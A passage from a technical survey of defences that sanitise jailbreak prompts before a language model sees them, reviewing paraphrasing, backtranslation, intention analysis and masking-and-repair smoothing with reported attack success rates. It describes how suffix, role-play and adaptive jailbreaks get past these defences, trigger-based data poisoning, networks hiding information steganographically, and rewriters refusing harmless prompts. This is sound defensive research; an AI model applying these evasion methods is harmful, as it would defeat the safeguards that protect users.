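which is low when a round trip in either direction returns to its starting point. *Learning to Clean* (2019) applies the method to noisy scans of documents. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with LM-based Text Augmentation* (2021) has a version for language, in which a model turns table entries into sentences and back.

Detoxification, which rewrites abusive text in a neutral style, is the use of these ideas closest to sanitising. Researchers first tried it without pairs. *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) describes one such method, which uses a masked language model to replace toxic words. The paper also reports that ParaDetox, a later model trained on pairs written by crowd workers, outperformed the unpaired methods. This suggests that pairs are worth having even for this easier task.

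Khondaker and colleagues' results show that removing more toxicity can make the output less similar to the input. Across several platforms, a classifier judged 67.9% of ParaDetox's outputs non-toxic, and their average similarity to the input was 82.2 out of 100. For a similar model that Khondaker and colleagues trained on machine-written pairs, 88.7% of outputs were judged non-toxic, but average similarity was 65.9. They also recognise that some texts can't be detoxified without changing their meaning, and they use a separate model to warn the user when this happens. Removing the harm from B or D always changes the meaning.

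### How a cycle can mislead

A round trip can succeed even if the meaning changes on the way, because the loss only requires the mapping to be reversible. S could turn the mail-fraud prompt into a question about growing tomatoes and a lock-picking prompt into one about baking, while A reverses both changes. Both questions look like clean prompts and every trip ends where it began, so the loss doesn't penalise the changed meaning. Real networks are less arbitrary, and designers can encourage them to preserve meaning. The data-to-text system, for example, uses one shared encoder for both sides so that similar content gets similar representations.

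Reversibility is an odd requirement for a sanitiser, because a network can meet it by hiding the information it appears to remove. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to convert aerial photographs into maps and back. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph although the map showed only plain grey there. The first network had stored the dots in the map as a faint pattern, and the second had learned to recover them from it. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map was enough to ruin the reconstruction.

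Chu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in complexity between the two collections. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without a hidden record doesn't determine which photograph it came from. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) also describes the mapping from the richer collection as many-to-one.

One request can have thousands of jailbreak wrappers, so the first half of the cycle loss, from attacked to clean and back, can be low only if S(x) records which wrapper x had, perhaps through its choice of synonyms or punctuation. It is uncertain whether such a record would still work as an attack on the target model, because only A is trained to decode it. Even so, the loss rewards S for keeping information that a sanitiser should discard. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the hidden information a separate channel. A simpler option for a sanitiser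 is to drop the first half of the loss and keep only the trip from clean to attacked and back, which amounts to back-translation.

### Applications to jailbreak prompts

Nobody appears to have published a jailbreak sanitiser trained by Noise2Noise, Noise2Self, Noisier2Noise or cycle consistency. The closest direct use of any of these methods is on images. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) describes one network that adds attacks to clean images and another that removes them, with a cycle loss linking the two. The attacks are imperceptible, so an attacked image already looks like the clean one, whereas very few jailbreak prompts resemble their clean versions that closely.

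*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes a defence that infers a prompt from the target model's answer and checks whether the model refuses the inferred prompt. The defence can fail when the inferred prompt doesn't reveal the harmful intent. It shares only a name with the training method called backtranslation, since it involves no training on unpaired data.

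## Asking a language model to rewrite the prompt

A developer can also skip the training. General-purpose language models already rewrite text on request, so it is enough to put an instruction in front of the incoming prompt and pass on whatever comes back. If g is the rewriting model and I is the instruction, then

S(x) = g(I ⊕ x)

This method needs no paired data because clean text is defined partly by the instruction I, written in plain English, and partly by what the model g learned about ordinary writing during training. Each prompt requires an extra call to a fairly large model, though such rewriters can also act as teacher models for smaller sanitisers. Most of the tests date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so their figures are best treated as historical.

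### Paraphrasing

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 to "paraphrase the following sentences" and limited its output to 100 tokens. They hoped it would reproduce ordinary instructions accurately but garble an adversarial string too badly for it to work. The attack was a 20-token suffix, as in input A, optimised on two small open models.

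Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna-7B and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco-7B, close to the 5% and 31% measured for the same requests with no suffix. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix, so paraphrasing could do little for it, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. In one example, the paraphraser changed a request to outline a plan for hacking into a secure network into a request to propose a strategy for breaching one. It also dropped the suffix, and the target model refused.

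Input B is harder because paraphrasing a role-play prompt usually leaves the role-play in place. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, which retested paraphrasing in 2024, gives an example. The jailbreak cast the model as a criminal mastermind planning a heist and dictated the opening words of the answer. The paraphrase changed the role to an "accomplished criminal strategist" and kept the dictated opening in politer words. GPT-3.5 began with exactly those words and went on to give the plan. The rewriter had followed its instruction to keep the meaning, but in prompts like this the attack is part of the meaning. With John, a widely shared jailbreak, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded more often with paraphrasing than without it.

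A 2026 retest in *Be Kind, Rewrite* supports the same conclusion, although it concerns cleaning training data. Some of the poisoned data contained trigger phrases, which teach a model to misbehave whenever they appear. Paraphrasing this data cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 41.0%. Other data had no triggers, but 2% of its examples were openly malicious. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 72.0% of harmful requests after training on that data, and with 73.3% after training on a paraphrase of it. Paraphrasing can break up a particular string while leaving a harmful meaning intact.

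### Where a rewriter goes wrong

Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered harmless prompts instead of paraphrasing them. The target model, Vicuna, received the answer as if the user had written it, and responded by thanking the user for the information. *LightDefense* (2025) still uses GPT-3.5 paraphrasing as a baseline, but adds an instruction to return only the paraphrase.

The rewriter can also refuse. GPT-3.5 returned an apology for some of the harmful requests, which explains why Alpaca did slightly better with paraphrasing than on plain requests with no attack. Jain and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, since an attack has to get past the safety training of two models. But the rewriter may refuse a harmless prompt that the target model would have answered.

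Harmless prompts lose detail too. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, paraphrasing lowered the performance of Vicuna and Alpaca by about 10% and Guanaco by 15%. Jain and colleagues suspect this was partly because of the stray answers. In the 2024 retest, the losses were smaller, and GPT-3.5 fell from 8.71 to 8.43 on a ten-point scale over 80 benign prompts. Input C would probably fare worse than either average, since a long error log can't fit into 100 tokens. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm leads to a reworded prompt instead of a refusal.

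The most serious failure is that the rewriter may follow instructions in the text it is meant to rewrite. It receives I and x as a single sequence of tokens, so an instruction hidden in a CV can affect the rewriter as easily as the target model. Jain and colleagues used the usual suffix search to find a string that made their paraphraser, Llama 2 7B, output another adversarial string of ten tokens exactly. An attacker could therefore find a string that breaks f and then a second string that makes g produce it. The search needed g's weights, and Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be much harder without them.

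### Telling the rewriter about the attack

A longer instruction can include a warning that someone may have tampered with the text. Two examples come from text classification, where the attacks are small edits rather than jailbreaks.

In their main prompt, which includes the correct label, Moraffah and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the role of a teacher marking a quiz. The altered sentence is the question, and the classifier's wrong label is the student's answer. The attack, TextFooler, could choose from 50 substitutes for each word. Purification raised classifier accuracy under this attack from 19.4% to 81.3% on news stories and from 2.8% to 73.5% on film reviews.

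They also tried shorter prompts on the news stories. Without the instruction to correct the label, accuracy was 78%, which they take as evidence that the method would work nearly as well if nobody knew the label. With a plain request for a paraphrase, accuracy was only 52.7%. Telling the rewriter about the attack therefore seems to help, though hints about the categories may explain part of the gap, and an open-ended prompt offers no such hints.

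Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, withhold the correct label. Their rewriter, LLAMOS, gets a description of the task and a warning that some inputs, but not all, contain an attack. It should leave natural sentences alone and reverse the attack in the others without changing the meaning. Six rules give further guidance:

- change as few characters as possible
- correct clear spelling errors
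- remove redundant symbols
- replace, delete, add or reorder words if necessary
- improve the structure for readability
- make sure the sentence is coherent and logical

These suit a film review better than input C.

Lin and colleagues tested LLAMOS on six language-understanding tasks against PromptAttack, which has a language model make nine kinds of small changes, from typos to new syntax. With GPT-3.5 as both rewriter and target, the average attack success rate fell by about 29 percentage points, to roughly 13% for the standard attack and 19% for a version that gives the attacking model worked examples. Results for Llama 2 7B were less consistent. On film reviews, the success rate fell from 66.8% to 21.2% for the standard attack, but only from 48.4% to 37.8% for the version with worked examples.

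One attack added a sad face, ":(", to a glowing review. LLAMOS deleted it only after a follow-up instruction described that kind of attack, so somebody had to know about the attack first. In another case, the attacker put "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless user name. LLAMOS removed the name but kept the "not". This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in the altered sentence shows what the original said.

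Lin and colleagues also had a second model attack the purified sentences again, for five rounds. Accuracy was between 84% and 96% after each purification and between 28% and 56% after each new attack. They conclude that neither side wins. But the attacking model was trying to fool the classifier alone, without LLAMOS in front of it, so the experiment doesn't show how well LLAMOS would defend against an adaptive attack.

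### Working back from the answer

The attacker writes the prompt but doesn't directly write the answer, so *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* reconstructs the request from the target model's answer. The method uses the target model f and a second language model h, neither of which needs extra training.

1. f answers the prompt, giving o = f(x). If o is a refusal, the system returns a fixed refusal and stops.
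2. h reads o, without x, and guesses the request that it answers. If several requests fit, h must give the most harmful one. Call the guess x′.
3. The system checks that x′ fits the answer. If it doesn't, the user gets o.
4. f answers x′. If it refuses, the user gets the fixed refusal. Otherwise the user gets o, and the system discards the new answer.

Suppose f complies with input B and starts to explain mail fraud. The second model receives only this explanation, not the detective story, and infers a prompt such as "How does one commit mail fraud?" The target model refuses that plain question, so the user gets a refusal. If f had refused B, the process would have ended at step 1. The refusal always has the same wording, so that an attacker can't learn anything from its details.

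This method handles input C better than paraphrasing does, because the target model works from the full log and a poor guess at the request does no harm unless f refuses it. However, the method can only add refusals, so it can't correct f if f wrongly refuses C at the start. It also does little for input D, because if f answers a plainly worded harmful request once, it will probably answer the reconstructed version too.

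The check in step 3 is the average log-probability of the first N tokens of the answer, given the guessed request:

(1/N) Σ log p(oᵢ | x′, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

A value of −2 or below counts as a mismatch. Without this check, Vicuna-13B's quality score on harmless prompts fell from 6.80 to 6.11, because f refused some badly guessed requests. With the check, the score was 6.34, still below the 6.69 for paraphrasing.

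Restoration was the stronger defence against attacks. These are the attack success rates for Vicuna-13B on 50 harmful requests, in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Restoration from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 92 | 16 | 2 |
| AutoDAN (readable jailbreaks from a genetic search) | 96 | 70 | 4 |
| PAIR (a model drafts and redrafts jailbreaks), run on the bare target model | 92 | 20 | 6 |
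| PAIR, run on the defended system | 92 | 96 | 44 |

These figures all make the defences look stronger than they are, because a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. In the last row, which matters most, PAIR could try its drafts on the whole system. Paraphrasing then gave no protection and restoration failed nearly half the time, even though PAIR needs no access to model weights. Nobody ran the suffix search or AutoDAN against the whole system, since both need output probabilities that are hard to define for a process with several stages. The paper also acknowledges that the second model may not cope with answers in cipher. Kaneko and colleagues later used restoration as a baseline.

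Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, also use the answer to find the intent, but they don't ask a model to put it into words. Their system compares short stretches of the prompt with short stretches of the unfinished answer and keeps those whose internal representations match. It then measures how strongly these fragments activate the model's refusal signal, and stops the answer if the score is too high. In their tests this kept attack success below 5% on Mistral 7B and near 3% on Llama 3 8B. The system is really a detector, since it never sends a cleaned prompt to the target model.

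### Stating the purpose before answering

Intention analysis gives both jobs to the target model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, put an instruction I₁ in front of the prompt, asking the model to state the user's essential intention with safety, ethics and legality in mind. A second instruction, I₂, then asks for a final answer that bears this intention in mind and strictly follows safety policy. In symbols,

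r = f(I₁ ⊕ x), y = f(I₁ ⊕ x, r, I₂)

For input B, r should be a statement that the user wants to know how to commit mail fraud. The full prompt stays in the conversation, as in Li and colleagues' system, so the benefit for C and the risk are the same.

Averaged over the attacks tried on each model, attack success fell from 82.1% to 1.1% on Vicuna-13B and from 60.0% to 3.7% on DeepSeek 67B. For most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues scored answers by searching for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Their figures for helpfulness are mixed, although they say it doesn't suffer. Vicuna-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose slightly, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek's from 86.4% to 78.6%.

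The stated intention may not be what makes the defence effective. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every intention with "[secret]" or random tokens, attack success on Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks rose but stayed below 10%, still far better than with no defence. They credit the format of the exchange. The instruction to follow safety policy may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna-13B still had an average attack success rate of 49.8% with a simple safety reminder in its system prompt. Recognising a harmful purpose doesn't guarantee a refusal either. On one set of jailbreaks, MPT-30B identified the intention almost every time but still gave harmful answers to 19.3% of them.

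The instruction to analyse the prompt is in the same message as the attack, so the attack can include text meant to override it. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of safety prompting in general, pointing out that some jailbreaks make a model ignore its safety instructions or take on a malicious role that overrides them. Intention analysis seems open to the same objection, although it does at least make the model write down a purpose before acting on the role.

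### Showing the rewriter harmless examples

*Be Kind, Rewrite* describes open-book benign rewriting, which gives the rewriter harmless examples to work from. For each text x, the system finds the three texts in a benign collection whose embeddings are most similar to that of x, and places them between the instruction and x. The rewriter is an 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, which addresses the problem of paraphrasers refusing to rewrite a text. The method was built for poisoned training data, and it rewrites the text before the target model trains on it.

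The paper claims to prove that the examples make a benign output more likely. It treats the rewriter as being in either a benign or a malicious mode. Let s be the instruction and b the examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the benign mode become

odds(benign | s, b, x) = [p(b | benign) / p(b | malicious)] × odds(benign | s, x)

If the fraction is greater than 1, the examples raise the odds. The proof assumes that it is, because the examples come from a benign collection. That is plausible for harmless texts picked at random, but the system picks the ones that most resemble x, and x doesn't appear in the fraction. The proof also assumes that the examples affect the output only by shifting the odds between the two modes. The result doesn't show how large the improvement is. It also doesn't show whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, since a rewriter that ignored x and copied one of the examples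 would produce benign text every time.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Across five trigger attacks and four models of up to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate averaged 30.7% with the examples and 40.2% with nearly the same instruction but no examples. Open-book rewriting also cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 72.0% to 33.4% on the data with openly malicious examples and no triggers, where plain paraphrasing failed on that model.

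Rewriting a harmless training set this way didn't lower the models' average benchmark scores. That is reassuring for training data, where losing a detail from one example in thousands hardly matters, but less so for a prompt like C. With B, the nearest harmless examples might well be questions about postal scams or detective work, and the rewrite would become more like them.

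## Restoring text with models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text can supply training pairs without anybody having to write the clean version of an attack. A researcher takes a normal sentence, damages it at random and trains a model to repair it, with the original sentence as the target. A defender can then damage every incoming prompt in the same way and have the model repair it, in the hope that the request survives and the attack doesn't. If z is the damaged prompt and M is the repair model, then

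z ~ p(z | x), S(x) = M(z)

where p(z | x) is the probability of each way of damaging x.

Because the training targets are real sentences, this method, unlike Noise2Noise, doesn't need noise that averages to zero. It works only if corrupting a prompt destroys the attack more easily than the request. It also treats probable text as clean, so typical text must be safe.

In image classification, where this method comes from, the repair model is often a diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that the added noise is much larger than the attacker's change and obscures it. The picture is still recognisable after the noise is added because the attacker changed so little. A jailbreak is often longer than the request inside it, so it is less obvious that noise can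 remove the jailbreak and leave the request.

### What random damage does to a suffix

Suppose input A consists of a 10-token request and a 20-token suffix, and the defender masks each token (replaces it with a blank) independently with probability β. The chance that n given tokens all remain unmasked is (1 − β)ⁿ.

| Masking rate β | Suffix untouched (20 tokens) | Request untouched (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
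| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

At a rate of 0.3 the suffix almost never gets through intact, but the request rarely does either. Masking on its own favours the request only because the request is shorter. The rest of the advantage has to come from the repair. If M restores each masked token correctly with probability ρ, and does so independently, the chance that n tokens come out unchanged is

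(1 − β + βρ)ⁿ

An invented example shows how the method is supposed to work. Suppose ρ is 0.9 for the request, whose words are predictable from one another, and 0.05 for the suffix. At β = 0.3, the request comes out unchanged 74% of the time and the suffix 0.1% of the time.

A low masking rate leaves too much of the attack in place, but raising the rate also removes the context that M needs. If β = 0.6 and ρ for the request drops to 0.6 as a result, the request comes out unchanged only 6% of the time.

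The calculation assumes that changing any single token disables the suffix. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that many tokens in adversarial strings can be removed or replaced, which suggests otherwise. If only five of the 20 tokens matter, the probability that all five stay unmasked is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which is too high for a defence that damages each prompt only once. Most of the methods below therefore make several damaged copies and take a vote.

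Neither calculation helps much with input B, because a role-play doesn't depend on its exact wording. If a 100-token wrapper loses 30 tokens and M restores 90% of them, three tokens will differ and the detective role-play will remain intact.

### Masking and refilling

Li, Song and Qiu (2023) applied the idea to text classifiers in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, describe that method and build on it. It uses BERT, a small model that learned language by filling in blanks:

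1. Make several copies of the text.
2. Mask random tokens in each copy.
3. Have BERT fill the blanks.
4. Classify each refilled copy and average the scores.

In Li, Song and Qiu's version, one BERT model fills the blanks and classifies the text. They train it on both tasks at once and include attacked examples in the training data.

Gietz and Kalita use one model to restore the text and an ordinary classifier to label it, with no attacked examples. The first model is BERT, fine-tuned on the task's training texts, such as news stories, so that when it fills in masked tokens it pulls an altered text back towards the way such texts normally read. They make 11 copies of each text and mask 30% of the tokens in each copy.

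They tried three ways of combining the 11 predictions. One averages the classifier's scores. Another reports each class's share of the votes, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The last reports 1 for the winning class and 0 for the others. These are the accuracies on 1,000 news stories under attack, in per cent:

| Defence | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TextFooler, 12 synonyms per word | TextFooler, 50 synonyms per word |
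|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| Li, Song and Qiu | not tested | 61.5 | 34.9 |
| MaskPure, average score | 68.9 | 63.9 | 53.5 |
| MaskPure, vote shares | 79.2 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| MaskPure, winner only | 87.8 | 85.8 | 84.0 |

MaskPure's accuracy without an attack stayed at about 96%, the same as the undefended classifier's, while Li, Song and Qiu's fell to 90.6%.

In the last two rows, reporting vote shares and reporting only the winner always give the same label, because the class with the largest share is the winner. The 15-point difference under the strongest attack therefore can't come from better cleaning. TextFooler swaps one word at a time and keeps the swaps that lower the score of the correct class. When the defence reports only 1 or 0, most swaps appear to do nothing, so the search has little to guide it. Gietz and Kalita recognise that such voting makes greedy attacks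 less effective and call for attacks that can handle it. The average-score row measures the cleaning more fairly. It is well above no defence, but only slightly above Li, Song and Qiu's result with 12 synonyms.

The film-review results are less one-sided. On a sample of 100 reviews, MaskPure's best accuracy under TextFooler with 12 synonyms was 82.0%, compared with 81.5% for Li, Song and Qiu's method. With 50 synonyms, MaskPure's best accuracy was 64.0% and their method's was 51.0%.

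In these experiments, typical text tends to get the right label, which is unsurprising because the classifier learned from such text. The experiments don't measure safety, because no label in either dataset depends on whether a request is harmful.

### Voting, with and without repair

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no repair model. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the target model on every copy. It then classifies each answer as a refusal or a successful jailbreak and returns one of the answers from the majority class. The method needs no training data, but the target model has to understand prompts full of typos, and its answers to harmless prompts get worse.

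Voting strengthens whichever outcome is already more common. The earlier suffix with five tokens that matter survives masking 17% of the time. With 11 independent copies, the chance that it survives in at least six is about 0.5%. But if a fluent role-play works on 80% of the damaged copies, it succeeds in a majority vote 98.8% of the time, so it jailbreaks the defended system more often than it would with a single damaged copy.

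In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) bring back the repair step and have the target model do it. The model receives each masked copy with an instruction to fill the blanks so that the text is fluent and keeps its meaning. It then answers the completed copy as usual, and the system votes over the answers. The method needs no extra training because it relies on the model's general training on ordinary text, but it requires a second pass through a large model for every copy.

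At masking rates above 60%, the system deletes the blanks instead of filling them. Ji and colleagues explain that guesses from so little context may change the sentence's meaning, and that deletion works much better in practice.

They compared the methods on Vicuna-13B. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that the model recognised as harmful and refused when 5%, 15% and 30% of the prompt was damaged.

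| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Masking without repair | Masking with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix, found on the bare model | 0 | 86 / 74 / 24 | 88 / 88 / 86 | 92 / 100 / 100 |
| PAIR, found on the bare model | 0 | 62 / 72 / 54 | 52 / 60 / 78 | 52 / 72 / 86 |
| PAIR, run on the defended system | 28 | 42 / 56 / 50 | 40 / 56 / 66 | 64 / 58 / 68 |

The zeros are by design, because the first two rows use only attacks that had already succeeded on the bare model. SmoothLLM drops to 24% partly because, at that noise level, the model often replies that it doesn't understand the prompt. Ji and colleagues don't count this as a refusal, so fewer than 76% of the attacks worked. Such a reply is safe enough when the prompt is harmful, but it doesn't help a user whose prompt is harmless.

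Repair clearly helps against suffixes, but its benefit against PAIR, which writes readable jailbreaks, is less certain. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, repair raised refusals from 40% to 64% at the lowest noise level, but by only two percentage points at each of the other levels. Even at the best setting, the model failed to refuse 32% of the attacks.

### DiffTextPure

*DiffTextPure* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that works as a separate cleaning step in front of any language model. As described in the later study by Chen and colleagues, the procedure first damages the prompt in one of two ways, either masking each token with probability β or replacing it with a random token from the vocabulary. A repair model then reconstructs the text and passes it to the target model or to a detector. In most of the experiments, the repair model is a diffusion language model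 trained to reverse this kind of damage.

An ideal repair model would follow Bayes' rule:

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(x₀) · p(z | x₀)

Here x₀ is a candidate for the original text. The first factor on the right is how likely x₀ is as ordinary text, and the second is how likely the damage process is to turn x₀ into z. The first factor should be low for text that contains a suffix. However, Chen and colleagues point out that real repair models only approximate the rule, and that their final output is not guaranteed to be more likely text.

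One of their examples is a request for an anonymous death threat, followed by an adversarial suffix. Restoration leaves the request intact but turns the suffix into different gibberish that no longer works, so the target model refuses. The restored prompt is clean in the sense that the model behaves correctly, although it still isn't readable, typical text.

In the other example, a user asks for instructions to hack into a corporate network, and the prompt has no suffix. The repair changes "hack into" to "log into", and the target model explains how to log in. Chen and colleagues present this as a success, because harmful requests are rare in the repair model's training text and the model tends to replace them with more benign ones. Under the original-text definition, it is a mistake. A security tester with permission to attack the network would get an answer to the wrong question, with no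 sign that the repair had changed the prompt.

The drift can also be towards harm. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the repair model, and their instructions include a worked example in which the blanks in a sentence about making a bomb become "tutorial" and "how", which are typical completions. They found that GPT-4o could rebuild a harmful-looking request from context even after the words that made it harmful had gone. That is useful for detection, which depends on the harm being visible, but it shows that the most typical repair depends on the text around the gap and isn't safe when that text is about bombs.

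When words were replaced at random instead of blanked out, GPT-4o had to identify which ones were wrong. It changed too many and often replaced harmful words with benign ones. Smaller models could hardly do the task. Vicuna repeated its instructions, and Llama 3 sometimes returned "(no output)".

DiffTextPure defended the target model very well against attacks that were not designed to get around it. Without a defence, Vicuna-7B refused none of 50 harmful requests carrying a standard optimised suffix. With DiffTextPure at β = 0.25, it refused 98% of them with either form of damage. Against AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks, refusals rose from 4% to 94%.

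By contrast, the defence made Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B refuse fewer ICA prompts, which are long, natural-looking attacks that contain demonstrations. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, 30% after masking and repair, and 16% after random replacement and repair. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to 69% and 73%, respectively. Llama 2 refused every prompt with or without the defence. Chen and colleagues say smoothing works best on short suffixes and less well on long, human-written attacks. The scoring may exaggerate the drop, since it counts any answer without one of ten set refusal phrases as a successful attack, even a harmless answer to an altered request. Still, these results are direct evidence against treating typical text as safe.

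When Chen and colleagues optimised suffixes against the whole defended system, Vicuna-7B still refused 86% of the requests with masking, 82% with random replacement and 62% with SmoothLLM. It refused none with any of the four defences that lacked randomness. They warn that the high figures may overstate the protection, because randomness can disrupt the search for a suffix without removing the weakness, which is one reason they turned to a mathematical guarantee.

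### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to a detector, a model that reads the repaired text and labels the request safe or unsafe. The system makes many damaged copies of a prompt x, repairs each one and runs the detector on it. Let g(x) be the share of copies that the detector labels unsafe. The system treats the prompt as harmful if g(x) is at least a threshold τ.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of a harmful prompt x, giving x′. How far can g fall? With masking, the damage covers all d changed positions with probability β^d. In those cases the two prompts look the same, so the detector gives the same verdicts. In the remaining cases, assume the worst, which is that the attacker escapes every time. This gives

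g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d)

If β = 0.1 and the detector flags 99.9% of the copies of x, then after two replacements it must still flag at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.9% of them. After three, the bound is 0.999 − 0.999 = 0, which guarantees nothing. If the detector flags only 90% of the copies of x, the bound is zero after one replacement.

The proof for random replacement is more complicated because any token can turn into any other, but the bound is very similar when the vocabulary is large. Chen and colleagues also prove that these bounds are the best possible when only g(x) is known about the detector.

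A guarantee of 0.9% is useful only with a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so the system flags a prompt if the detector flags about five in 100,000 copies of it. They chose this value by running the system on harmless prompts with 100,000 copies each. Because those prompts set the threshold, they don't provide an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. In a sensitivity test, raising τ to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero. With τ at 0.000046, a live system would need about 22,000 copies of a prompt to expect one flagged copy, so the figures describe what is provable more than a system anyone would deploy.

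On 50 short harmful requests, the average guarantee for a GPT-4o detector covered 2.02 replaced tokens. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make each request harmless, and these sets averaged about three tokens. An attacker who replaces all of those has changed the request itself, so no detector should be certified for much more than two replacements.

They tested suffixes separately. Leaving the first ten tokens of each request undamaged, they added padding after the request and damaged everything else at β = 0.25. For a Llama 3 8B detector, the average guarantee was 6.57 replaced tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. That is well short of the 20-token suffixes in their own attacks. It also counts replacements inside a padded region of fixed length, so it doesn't cover an appended suffix of any length an attacker likes. SmoothLLM's figure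 in the same test was 5.26, but in characters. (Robey and colleagues' own analysis has no guarantee for individual prompts and assumes that changing more than a certain number of characters breaks an attack.)

The guarantee does not cover a fluent role-play such as B. The proof allows only replacements, and turning a plain question about mail fraud into a detective story means inserting a paragraph. Even if padding made the two texts equally long, they might differ in 100 positions, and 0.25¹⁰⁰ has 60 zeros after the decimal point. One could compute a guarantee around B itself, but it would start from the detector's existing classification of B, so it would be useful only if the detector already flagged B.

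The guarantee also does not cover the target model's answers. The same formula would apply if g were the probability of a safe answer. But with β = 0.25 and two replaced tokens, it would guarantee only that this probability is at least 0.25², or about 6%, even if the model were always safe on the original prompt.

### How much to mask

The guarantee shrinks as the masking rate β rises, because masking removes more of the request's meaning. For Llama 3 8B with masking, the average number of replaced tokens the guarantee covered fell from 1.82 at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at 0.25, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9. Higher rates are more likely to mask the attacker's changes, but they also mask more of the words that make a request recognisably harmful. If a request depends on two words, the action and its target, masking hides both in 1% of copies at β = 0.1 and in 25% at β = 0.5.

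In the suffix test the guarantee rose with the rate instead, to 12.35 tokens at β = 0.5 and to infinity at β = 1. At β = 1 the system erases everything after the first ten tokens, so neither a suffix nor the rest of the question can affect it. Chen and colleagues add that an unlimited guarantee is misleading anyway, because a few words telling the model not to answer can make a harmful request harmless, and a detector should register that change.

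Masking rates from text classification are therefore a poor guide for prompts. Gietz and Kalita cite RanMASK, which masks words without refilling them and still identified the topic of 91.1% of news stories with 90% of the words hidden. A story about football contains so many words related to sport that a tenth of its words is enough to identify the topic. A request has few redundant words, and an error log may have none. If input C is 500 tokens long, masking 30% of it and restoring 90% of the blanks correctly would leave 15 wrong tokens, probably including the error codes. A vote can't correct these tokens because it only determines whether to refuse or answer.

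### Cleaning hidden states

*DiffuseDef*, *MC2F* (presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) and *MANATEE* (February 2026) clean a model's hidden states and produce no cleaned text. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes between reading a prompt and answering it. If f₁ is the part of the model before the correction, f₂ the part after it, and M now repairs hidden states, then

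y = f₂(M(f₁(x)))

Hidden states can shift slightly in any direction, as pixels can and words can't. But an attack doesn't shift them at random, so the image result isn't guaranteed to hold for them. The defender needs access to the model's internals, which most applications built on a hosted model don't have. Nobody can read the corrected states to check what the correction removed, either.

A repair model of this kind can learn only what is typical of its training texts, so it may distort the state for C, which is harmless but unusual. The effect on D depends on the training set, as it does with unmatched collections. If the set includes plain harmful requests, the correction leaves D unchanged and the target model can refuse it, but if the set contains only harmless requests, the correction may push D towards one of them.

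Scherbakov and colleagues made models' answers less harmful by pushing hidden states back along directions linked to particular concepts. This is only weak evidence for these methods, because they move hidden states towards the average for ordinary text instead.

Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, also from AAAI 2026, separates a prompt's adversarial components from its benign ones in a latent space (a numerical representation of the text) before sanitising it. This addresses a weakness of random damage, which hits the request as often as the attack. The separation is easy to picture for A, but in B it is hard to say which components are adversarial, because the detective story is harmless on its own and the harm lies in the request that the sanitiser would be trying to keep.

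Few studies have tested these ideas on chatbots so far. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogued 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences, and only four were defences within its scope. Three of those protect text classifiers, and the fourth protects a model that handles both images and text. Making text typical again usually restores a classifier's correct label, but the ICA results suggest that a repaired chatbot prompt can read naturally and still be a jailbreak.

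## Generating pseudo-targets for training

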